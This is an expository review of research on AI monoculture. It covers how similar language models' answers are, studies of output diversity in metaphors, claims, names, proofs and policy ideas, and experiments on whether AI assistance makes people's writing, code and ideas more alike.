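Perhaps the most compelling objection, for Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared system explores too little. An unlucky start can mislead everyone who sees the same results, as it did the doctors who abandoned a better treatment after one bad trial. Hedden and Raghavan prove this for people who each pick whichever of two options has done better so far. Over a long enough period, such people are more likely to misidentify the better option if they all share their results than if they learn in separate groups. But the two note that some exploration still happens, because large platforms deliberately test unproven options and some users ignore recommendations. Hiring also forces some exploration, because only one firm can hire the top applicant and the rest must go further down the list.

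### From hiring to advice

A million people can all follow the same advice to learn Python, whereas each job goes to only one applicant. Employers who share a ranking have to go down the list to fill their jobs, which protects applicants as a whole. Nothing forces people who share an adviser to try the lower-ranked options, so a good programming language or a promising theory can be left with no followers at all. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about film awards. If all the juries used the same ranking, one actor could win every prize, although Hedden and Raghavan expect competition between the ceremonies to limit this.

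The two-firm paradox applies to advice only if the people who take it are rivals. Two investors who buy the same undervalued shares may reduce each other's profits, but someone who treats a burn correctly loses nothing if a neighbour does the same. Shared errors, by contrast, matter as much for advice as for hiring. They especially mislead people who seek a second opinion, because an assistant prone to the same errors will confirm the mistake.

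The remedy of combining many estimates only partly applies to AI assistants. A language model has learned from texts by a vast number of people, so in a sense it already combines many sources. But a recommendation of a programming language can't be an average of Python and JavaScript, in the way that firms can average their estimates of an applicant's value.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

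Asking a second company's assistant adds little if both companies' models make the same mistakes. Several studies have found that models agree surprisingly often on multiple-choice tests. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that such findings depend heavily on how much agreement the researchers expected.

The simplest baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and err independently, both are right or both wrong with probability

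p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models that are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions if their errors were independent and all the questions were equally hard. But suppose each model gets 95% right on the easy half of the questions and 45% right on the hard half. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, and their errors on any given question are still independent, yet they are both right or both wrong on 70.5% of the questions. A researcher who expected 58% would mistake this effect of question difficulty for monoculture.

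Jo and colleagues tested this on 72 models' answers to 14,042 questions and 451 models' answers to 11,994 harder ones. They began with two existing measures. Kim and colleagues' measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. Its baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, so two models would match one time in three on a question with four options. Goel and colleagues' measure compares two models' agreement with the level their accuracy predicts. By these measures, many pairs of models seemed strongly alike. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, including how tempting each wrong option was, the excess agreement shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs.

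This doesn't prove that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks just like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation emerged as they added other companies' models, because some of the "hard" questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

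The choice of baseline matters most for claims about causes, such as whether shared training data makes models alike. For someone who wants a second opinion, the raw rate of shared mistakes is more useful than the excess over a baseline, because getting the same wrong answer from both assistants is a problem even if the question was hard. However, a rate from multiple-choice tests may not hold for open-ended questions, where similarity takes other forms.

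### Who accepts the default answer

Monoculture also depends on how much people tell the assistant about what they want. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model this for tasks where many outputs would be good enough and people differ only in taste, such as how long an abstract should be. Tastes follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The assistant knows the curve but not where a particular user is on it. The user sends a message s about their taste, with as much or as little precision as they like, and gets back

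output = w·s + (1 − w)·μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + σ_U²)

Here σ_U is the noise in the message. A vague message is noisy, so the assistant relies mostly on the average taste. A precise message gets a better match but takes more effort. Users either choose the precision that minimizes the squared mismatch plus the effort of communicating, or do the task alone with a fixed amount of effort.

The table applies these equations to four users, with σ and the price of communication both set to 1 and the cost of working alone set to 1.2.

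| Distance from average taste (in standard deviations) | What the user does | Effort | Squared mismatch | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | Steers the assistant | 0.76 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Works alone | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Users with rarer tastes are worse off overall. But the user at 0.85 gets the output furthest from what they wanted, because their taste is just close enough to the average that correcting the default isn't worth the effort. With these settings, about 61% of people accept the default.

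When everyone uses the same assistant, what they produce varies less than their tastes do, even though each user has made a rational choice. Making it easier for users to convey their preferences, for instance by having the assistant remember them, reduces this loss of variety. A small political slant in the assistant would barely affect users' average satisfaction, so the company might never notice it, but it would still shift what people write.

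Castro and colleagues also train each new assistant on the previous round's outputs. This makes it harder for users to move away from the default, and if everyone keeps using the assistant and all tastes fall within some fixed limit, all outputs eventually become identical. If people can work alone, those with the rarest tastes stop using the assistant when steering it takes too much effort, and their work brings some variety back into the training data. The model doesn't include output quality, so it can't be used to predict whether a user with an unusual but correct belief would defend it or accept the default.

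### Whether competition restores variety

People who sell what they make have a reason not to accept an AI tool's default output. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) considers producers who use the same tool and earn less when their outputs coincide. Suppose two novelists each choose between writing a crime novel and a western. A crime novel earns 3 and a western earns 2, but if both choose the same genre, they split that amount. If both always write crime, they earn 3 between them and leave the demand for westerns unmet.

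Each author does better by sometimes writing a western. They settle at writing crime 80% of the time, because an author then expects 1.8 from either genre. Together they now earn 3.6 on average. They would earn 3.8 if both wrote crime only 60% of the time, but neither has a reason to write westerns that often, since part of the benefit goes to the other author. Raghavan proves in general that adding competitors or strengthening the penalty for similarity increases variety, but that variety does not exceed the level that would be best for everyone and usually falls short of it.

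He tested the theory with six small open language models playing Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Players who gave the same answer split the point, and each could adjust the model's temperature. As the number of players grew, the best strategy was to raise the temperature, which made the answers more varied. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi 3.5 only 68%. With more players, Phi 3.5 did better than Llama 3.1 because it had more valid answers to offer. A benchmark that scores only one answer per question would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order for a game with many players.

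Changing the prompt's wording made much less difference than changing the model, even though some prompts asked for answers nobody else would think of. The result may not hold for current assistants, which are far stronger than these models.

Competition encourages diversity only if people lose something by being similar. Raghavan's example is teachers who use AI to write homework. They lose nothing if their problem sets are alike, at least until some of them put the solutions online. Likewise, nobody earns less for sharing a neighbour's view on assisted dying, so there is no market pressure for opinions to differ.

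### Shared and personalized assistants

Personalization could preserve variety without competition. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) studies this for writing style, which it represents by how often an author uses certain words and constructions. In the model, each author's style gradually moves towards a weighted mixture of the style they prefer and the assistant's style.

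If everyone uses the same unchanging assistant, the differences between authors shrink to 1 − λ of their original size. With λ at 0.5, they halve. If the company keeps retraining the shared assistant on what the authors write, the style they converge towards changes, but the differences between them still halve. With a personalized assistant, the differences shrink to

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

where ρ is the share of the retraining feedback that comes from the author's own writing and not from everyone's. If ρ is two-thirds, authors keep 75% of their differences, and if ρ is 1, they keep all of them. In simulations with 100 authors, whose λ varied, a measure of stylistic diversity rose from about 0.057 to 0.171 as ρ went from 0 to 1. Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit these numbers to real writing, so they indicate a direction and not the size of any actual effect.

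The researchers then let authors choose λ themselves. Writing in the standard style makes an author easier to read but makes other authors less distinctive by comparison, which the author has no reason to consider. In some cases every author conforms even though all would be better off if nobody did, much like the two firms with their shared algorithm. If no one values distinctiveness, the same convergence is just useful standardization.

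A fully personalized assistant keeps writers different from one another by giving each of them more of their own style. Writing stays diverse across the population, but no writer sees a wider range of styles than before. If the same happened with opinions, people would still disagree, but each would hear mainly their own side.

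## How alike language models' answers are

The theory of monoculture assumes that people who rely on the same assistant, or on similar ones, get much the same answers. On multiple-choice tests, researchers can check this by counting how often two models pick the same option. A request for a poem or a business idea has no fixed options, so researchers first have to decide when two replies count as the same. Some compare whole texts with a similarity score, and others count the ideas, claims or names in them.

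### Similarity scores

The best-known evidence is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for their main experiment, in which each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. They set the temperature to 1 and excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which keeps replies coherent but also removes some unusual ones.

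To compare the replies, Jiang and colleagues used embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The score for two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. The lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, score 0.8. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the two texts share 80% of their content.

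The researchers averaged the similarity score over all pairs of the 50 replies each model gave to a request, and this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages for pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. The average for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a page about wealth and success, though both are made by Alibaba.

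More randomness made the answers only a little more varied. At a temperature of 2, with a filter against incoherent text, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. There was also no single best reply for the models to converge on. When 25 people judged which of two replies to a request was better, they often disagreed.

### What to compare the scores with

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired replies typically score between 0.1 and 0.2, but in the current version of the paper they add that this only indicates the scale and is not a matched baseline. For example, a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen score low because their topics differ, however unoriginal both are.

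Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a stricter baseline, using pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. The replies came from 43 of the original models and covered 50 of the requests. The researchers identified the ideas in two ways, by clustering the replies' embeddings and by having a language model, Claude Fable 5, assign one main idea to each of 100 replies per request for 15 requests.

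| Pairs of replies | Median score | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (language model's labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different groups (clustering algorithm) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | not given | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from the original high-randomness test, and the figures at ordinary settings were at least as high.

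Two replies can therefore score above 0.7, and fairly often above 0.8, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They still share a topic and language, and usually have a similar length and tone. But part of the original effect remains, since pairs chosen without regard to their ideas score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

The stricter baseline may be too high. It comes from models' replies, so if all models write in a similar style, even pairs of replies with different ideas will score higher for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared style adds almost nothing to the similarity of replies to different requests, but they couldn't rule out an effect among replies to the same request.

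Embedding scores are also a weak guide to whether two replies express the same idea. A pair of replies with the same idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Two models can also have the same average similarity when their ideas are distributed very differently. Suppose that pairs of answers with different ideas score 0.7 and pairs with the same idea score 0.9. A model that gives each of two ideas half the time repeats an idea in half of all pairs, so its average is 0.8. A model that gives one idea 70% of the time, and a new idea every other time, also averages about 0.8, because 49% of its pairs (0.7²) share an idea. The second model gives many more ideas, but it also gives its most common idea more often.

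Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity between models by taking the 50 most similar replies out of all 1,250 to each request and counting how many models had written them. The average was about eight, whereas models with entirely separate answers would give a count of one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this measure lacks a baseline for models whose replies are thoroughly mixed. In that case, 50 random replies would come from about 22 of the 25 models, since each model would have a 12.5% chance of being absent. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but the comparison is rough because the most similar replies aren't a random draw.

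### One metaphor for time

Counting ideas directly avoids some of these problems. The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of the models' replies seemed to show two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues now describe these more cautiously in the caption as two visually prominent regions. When Schaeffer and colleagues made such a plot from the replies of the 43 models, its two dimensions captured only about 18% of the variation.

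They also collected 750 new replies from 15 mostly newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 labelled nearly all of the replies by what they compared time to, using only their text. A second run, without access to the first run's labels, checked 100 replies and agreed in every case on whether the river was present.

| Metaphor | Share of all 750 replies | Share of the 617 replies with one metaphor |
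|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| Effective number of metaphors | 6.23 | 1.86 |

The shares in the middle column add up to more than 100% because 132 replies gave a list of metaphors. Most of the variety came from these lists. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 appeared only in lists, and without the lists the effective number of metaphors falls from 6.23 to 1.86. Three of Google's Gemini models wrote about 125 of the 132 lists, and OpenAI's models wrote none.

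Six people who ask for a metaphor therefore won't necessarily get six different ones, despite the effective number of 6.23. People who got a single metaphor nearly always got the river, while people who got a list saw several metaphors at once. The river came first in only 45 of the lists (34%), so a user who took the first item would usually have got a different metaphor. This may reflect the particular models that write lists, since all 15 models got the same request for one metaphor and only five ever answered with a list.

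The replies of the 43 original models were even more concentrated. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, so the description of two clusters overstated how varied the replies were. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that one metaphor dominates, but they argue that the rarer ones matter because they show that models can produce alternatives without retraining.

Replies about time also draw on an unusually narrow range of ideas. Schaeffer's team had the language model label the idea in each of 100 replies on each of twelve topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the replies about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. When the prompt asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's average share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies with an identifiable idea, but the effective number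 of ideas did not rise significantly.

### Claims in models' replies and on web pages

Many people also use assistants to learn facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. They collected 1.7 million replies from 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 English prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay.

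A language model split the replies into 70 million short claims. The researchers counted two claims as the same if each implied the other, and computed the effective number of claims for each model and topic. A sample in which many claims appear only once has probably missed many others, so they reduced the more complete samples until all the models' samples were equally complete. For comparison, they did the same with the top 40 pages that Google returned for each topic.

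The web pages had an average effective number of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Receiving search results along with the question also raised models' effective number by about 660, on a base of 940.

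Despite progress on claims, models can still repeat themselves in creative tasks. On metaphors, the mostly newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average similarity of 0.805, much like the older models in *Artificial Hivemind*.

Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more and so repeat the same material. Another possible reason is that smaller models tend to make more mistakes, which would count as variety because the measure includes false claims. If only valid answers counted, the difference in epistemic diversity between large and small models could be smaller.

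The web pages offered a wider range of claims than the models did, but this doesn't show that people who searched the web learned different things from one another. Nobody reads replies to 200 prompts, and few people read 40 web pages. Two people who search for "democracy" may also see much the same pages, and most searches end without a click.

The models also drew more on some people's knowledge than on others'. For eight countries, the researchers checked which of the models' claims about local events and public figures also appeared on Wikipedia. For five countries, the claims matched the English articles significantly better than those in the local language, and the reverse wasn't true for any country. All the prompts were in English, so someone who asks in Hindi or Portuguese might get different results.

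### Names and proofs

Kirsten and colleagues used Wikipedia's lists of physicists, poets and four other professions to measure how many of the valid answers a model covers. They tested ten models with 36 prompts, such as "Name a well-known physicist" or a request for a short poem about a well-known chemist.

One study distinguishes the diversity that users get by default from the diversity that someone can recover by deliberate effort. To measure the first, the researchers sent the same prompt repeatedly in separate conversations. To measure the second, they told the model each time to avoid everyone it had already named. When asked 100 times for a well-known physicist without exclusions, Gemini 3 Flash produced one distinct valid name. With the exclusions, it produced 97.

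Averaged across all the prompts, ten ordinary replies contained 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Raising the temperature barely increased the variety. At a higher temperature, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a different story about a chemist, but the chemist was still Antoine Lavoisier.

Most users won't keep a list of exclusions, so the researchers also tried two simpler requests. In one, they asked "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in the same conversation. In the other, they asked for ten responses at once. The table gives the number of different valid names across all 36 prompts, with ten responses per prompt.

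| How the researchers asked | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | All ten models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt in ten separate conversations | 41 | 34 | 227 |
| One request for ten responses | 96 | 90 | 345 |
| Repeated requests for a different person | 124 | 151 | 511 |
| New conversations with earlier names excluded | 133 | 133 | 275 |

For every model, all three ways of asking for alternatives produced more different names than ordinary prompting. With follow-up questions, ten responses contained an average of 8.2 different names, up from 2.9. But the approach that gives one user the most variety may not give a group the most. Excluding earlier names worked about as well as follow-up questions within a single model, but produced only about half as many different names across the ten models combined. Kirsten and colleagues explain that exclusions led the models to name the same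 sequence of less famous people.

Asking for more names also has limits. When asked for up to 100 per prompt, some models ran out of valid ones. Qwen 2.5, a small open model, listed Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher, and 71% of its names were invalid.

The coverage figures overstate how narrow the models' answers are. In about 6,000 ordinary replies, the models together named 70 physicists, or 6% of the 1,077 on Wikipedia's list. But the prompts asked for well-known people, and most people on a list that long aren't well known. Coverage of composers was only 2%, largely because Wikipedia lists nearly 5,000. The small number of names in ten replies is better evidence of narrowness, since there are certainly more than four well-known physicists.

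In mathematics, the researchers gave the models nine problems that each have several known proofs. Models repeatedly used Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. For Fermat's little theorem, another result about primes, the two Gemini models used induction, whereas OpenAI's models mostly derived it from Euler's more general theorem. A student who also asked the other company's assistant would have seen a new method for Fermat's theorem, but probably not for the infinitely many primes. The researchers classified each proof by its approach without checking whether it was correct.

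Such questions are common. In a sample of 500 short questions that people had put to ChatGPT, GPT-4o labelled 75% as allowing more than one valid answer.

### Which ideas become rarer

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which solutions to climate change are missing from models' answers, which a total count doesn't show. They compared models that had only learned to predict text with post-trained versions from the same eight families. They asked each model for a one-sentence solution in 64 different ways, repeated each prompt 50 times, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

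The post-trained models gave less varied solutions, mentioning renewable energy much more often, and alternative economic systems and social or political change less often. For large post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those for the smaller models without post-training. Peter and colleagues describe this as 45 times more likely, but multiplying the odds by 45 does not multiply the probability by 45. For example, if a model mentions renewables in 10% of its replies, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, or about 83% of replies, which is roughly eight times as often.

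The same happened with poverty and homelessness. Post-trained models suggested universal basic income and retraining more often, and reforms of pensions or of how landlords operate less often. Basic income and landlord reform both have much of their support on the left, so the shift doesn't follow a simple political line. Some changes also went in different directions for different models. The eight open families mentioned nuclear energy less often after post-training, but a group of commercial models that included GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku mentioned it much more often.

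A shift after post-training isn't necessarily a loss. Models that have only learned to predict text also produce more irrelevant text, and a good adviser asked to name the best solution in one sentence might say renewable energy every time. The study shows more clearly that someone reading many replies from post-trained models would rarely see a political or economic proposal. Peter and colleagues think this matters because climate policy needs social and political change as well as new technology.

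### Models compared with people

None of these studies measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. People might also give similar answers. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and many people would presumably name Einstein if asked for a physicist. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human replies to three requests, but they didn't use the replies because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

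The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether models' answers are less varied than people's, or by how much. There is much stronger evidence that a single model keeps returning to a few answers, because the counts of metaphors and names don't rely on embedding scores. The counts also show that models can often give other valid answers when asked. The most common answer is often the same across models from different companies, as with the river, but not always, as the proofs of Fermat's little theorem show.

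These results apply most directly to isolated requests, because most of the experiments left out earlier conversations and personal details, which could make the replies to different people less alike. These experiments also used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models make more varied claims, but their metaphors are just as repetitive, so it is unclear how alike the latest models' answers would be.

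## Whether AI help makes writing and ideas more alike

People choose what to ask an assistant, reject some of its suggestions and rewrite the ones they accept, so their work could stay varied even if the model's answers are repetitive. Two experiments published in 2024 gave early evidence that AI help can still make people's work more alike. Padmakumar and He found that different people's essays were more alike when they wrote with a post-trained model, but not when they wrote with a model that had only learned to predict text. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used another creativity aid.

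Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, objects that research of this kind often takes similar text as a sign of similar thinking. Suppose two students write about how their town could reduce traffic. Their wording converges if they use the same words and sentence patterns. Their meaning converges if they make the same claims and reach the same conclusion. Their ideas converge if they choose to discuss the same proposal, such as a congestion charge. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an editor could polish every sentence of an essay about a congestion charge and delete its one reservation, which would change the wording and make a hesitant argument confident but leave the idea the same.

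### Wording

The clearest evidence on wording comes from having models rewrite texts that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished 1,000 such stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers under neutral instructions, such as a request to rephrase the text. The researchers gave each text a complexity score based on five measures, including how often words repeat and how far apart grammatically linked words are, and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

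The variance fell significantly, by between about a fifth and a half, in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and source in the main results, but it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Variance is based on squared distances, so when it halves, the typical distance from the average shrinks by only about 29%.

Rewriting also weakened the clues that texts give about their authors. Sourati and colleagues trained programs on the original texts to guess traits such as age, personality and political party. On the rewritten versions, the programs' accuracy scores fell by about six percentage points, and they guessed "older", "male" and "Democrat" too often. Part of this drop may arise because programs trained only on originals would do worse on any text altered in an unfamiliar way. Some of the links that rewriting supposedly erased were also already very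 weak. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough to make it statistically insignificant.

Autocomplete suggestions can make writing from different cultures more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) randomly assigned 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Each person wrote four short texts in English: descriptions of a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Those with suggestions took roughly half their text from the model.

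The average embedding similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity within each country rose less, by 0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans. Indians with suggestions moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the writing of unaided Americans, while Americans with suggestions moved only 0.12 towards that of unaided Indians. The paper overstates the statistical significance of its results, because its main test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although they came from 118 people.

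Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to predict the writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which don't mention dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, only slightly above the roughly 55% it would have scored by always guessing India. Better grammar doesn't explain the drop, since suggestions reduced errors about equally in both countries.

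Pieces of writing can become more alike even as each uses a wider range of words. Agarwal's Indian participants used a wider range of words with suggestions than without, which closed the gap between them and the Americans. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared online news articles from 2018 and 2024 to see whether AI had already reduced the range of words in them. One standard measure of that range was higher in 2024, as was the share of words typical of AI text. The range measure covers variety within an article, so its rise doesn't rule out articles becoming more like each other.

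### Meaning

Sourati and colleagues report that the rewritten texts kept their meaning. They compared each text with its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs by hand and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3.

These checks show that a rewrite stays close to its original, but they don't show whether different authors' texts become more alike. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and one of 0.8 to about 37 degrees. If two essays with a similarity of 0.8 each moved 18 degrees towards the other, they would end up almost identical, yet each would still score 0.95 against its original. This is the extreme case. Rewrites that moved in unrelated directions would not bring the essays together, so the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

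*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction in which students and AI models changed the same essays. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In embedding space, the students' revisions moved the essays slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar.

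Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, and the models changed the style a great deal, removing 40 to 60% of the pronouns when asked for a general revision. Individual sentences are better evidence that the meaning changed too. One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. This example was selected, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

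In an experiment from the same paper, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. 45 worked without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. According to GPT-4o, which classified the essays, participants who had GPT-4o mini write much of their essay took a neutral position 68.9% more often than those without AI. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the essays written without AI were neutral, for example, about 68% of the essays by those who relied heavily on AI would be.

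The study randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55 who had access, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 without access. People without a firm view may be more willing to let the assistant write their essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Randomization supports comparing all 55 with the 45. If the 28 wrote neutral essays as often as the 45 did, neutral essays were about a third more common among the 55. This is still a large difference, but half the size of the headline figure.

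Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the unaided group. So people may notice the loss without thinking it worth correcting, much like the users in Castro and colleagues' model who accept a default that doesn't quite suit them.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their summaries suggest, because Sourati and colleagues' measure could miss a shift that many texts share. The papers also used different tasks. A light polish leaves a story's events, and so most of its meaning, unchanged, but changing a few words can soften or reverse the thesis of an opinion essay. The amount of AI use clearly matters in the happiness experiment, but it can't explain everything, since even grammar corrections moved the essays about cars in a shared direction. The size of the change also depended on the model, with GPT-5 mini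 changing those essays the most and Claude Haiku the least.

### Approaches to a programming problem

In computer code, it is easier to separate how something is written from what it does. Burtch studied 61,565 programs published on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. The programs came from 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026.

One detail shows how far a convention can spread. Many of these programs set a starting number for their random choices. Developers mostly regard the value as unimportant, and 42 was already popular because of Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a number used 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month, and afterwards it grew by about 1.2. (Burtch's text gives the later growth as 0.92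 points, but in the paper's regression that is the amount by which the monthly growth increased.)

Burtch then compared whole programs within each competition, ignoring the starting numbers. One set of measures used the code's syntax, meaning its words and symbols. The other used embeddings from a model trained on code. In a test, these embeddings grouped programs by method even when the variable names differed. For each set, Burtch calculated the average distance between programs and the effective rank, which applies the formula for the effective number to the directions in which programs vary. A lower effective rank means that the programs differ in fewer ways.

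| | Syntax | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance at ChatGPT's release | 0.777 | 0.556 |
| Change in its monthly trend (95% interval) | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Effective rank at ChatGPT's release | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| Change in its monthly trend (95% interval) | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | +0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

Syntax became more alike on both measures, while approach didn't change significantly on either. Average distance in approach could still have fallen as steeply as it did in syntax, since its interval includes a decline that large. Effective rank is stronger evidence that approaches stayed varied, because its interval includes at most a very slight decline. Burtch also estimated the share of AI-written code in each competition. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, average distance was 0.017 lower in syntax and 0.009 lower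 in approach. Both associations are significant, so approaches may have converged a little where people used AI most.

Burtch's explanation is that people converge on the choices they delegate. A Kaggle contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use without saying what to call the variables or how to load the data. Variable names and data loading did converge, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. If so, people who let the assistant choose the algorithm would converge on algorithms too. Contestants have a reason to choose the algorithm themselves, because a different approach may win, but someone who only wants a bug fixed may not care how the assistant does it.

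Even shared details could be harmful. Contestants can see their programs' scores on a public part of the test data, but scores on a hidden part decide the final ranking. In competitions where the programs were more alike, scores dropped more from the public part to the hidden part. Burtch treats this as an association, but one would expect it if many contestants had fitted their programs to the same quirks of the public data.

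*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which programmers' solutions to algorithmic problems were significantly more alike when they used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Each of the 20 programmers completed four tasks, two alone and two with Copilot. Half of the 80 solutions were to algorithmic problems with strict limits on time or memory, and half were to open-ended design tasks. With Copilot, participants spent less time coming up with ideas, but their solutions contained a similar number of unique ideas.

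Some of that similarity may exist because the code written with Copilot worked better. A problem with strict limits may have only a few good solutions but many possible wrong ones, in which case the group would have lost mistakes and not valid methods. The unaided programmers also had no access to the web or to documentation, unlike in ordinary work. And with four algorithmic problems, there were only about five solutions per problem in each condition. The result suggests that solutions can be more similar even when the number of ideas is the same, but the study is too small to contradict Burtch's finding from Kaggle.

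### Ideas

In randomized experiments by Lee and Chung, participants worked with or without ChatGPT on tasks such as thinking of a gift or inventing a toy that used a brick and a fan, and each submitted one idea. Ideas from ChatGPT users were rated as more creative on average. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalyzed the experiments by comparing the ideas with one another. Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. In the toy task, 94% of their ideas overlapped with someone else's, whereas every idea from people working without AI was unique. Nine ChatGPT users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*.

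The 45 comparisons reuse data from the same five experiments, so they are not independent. The toy task is also an extreme case. In another of the experiments, diversity did not clearly fall, perhaps because the task left little room for variety. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* adds that participants often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, so some of the convergence came from how people used the assistant.

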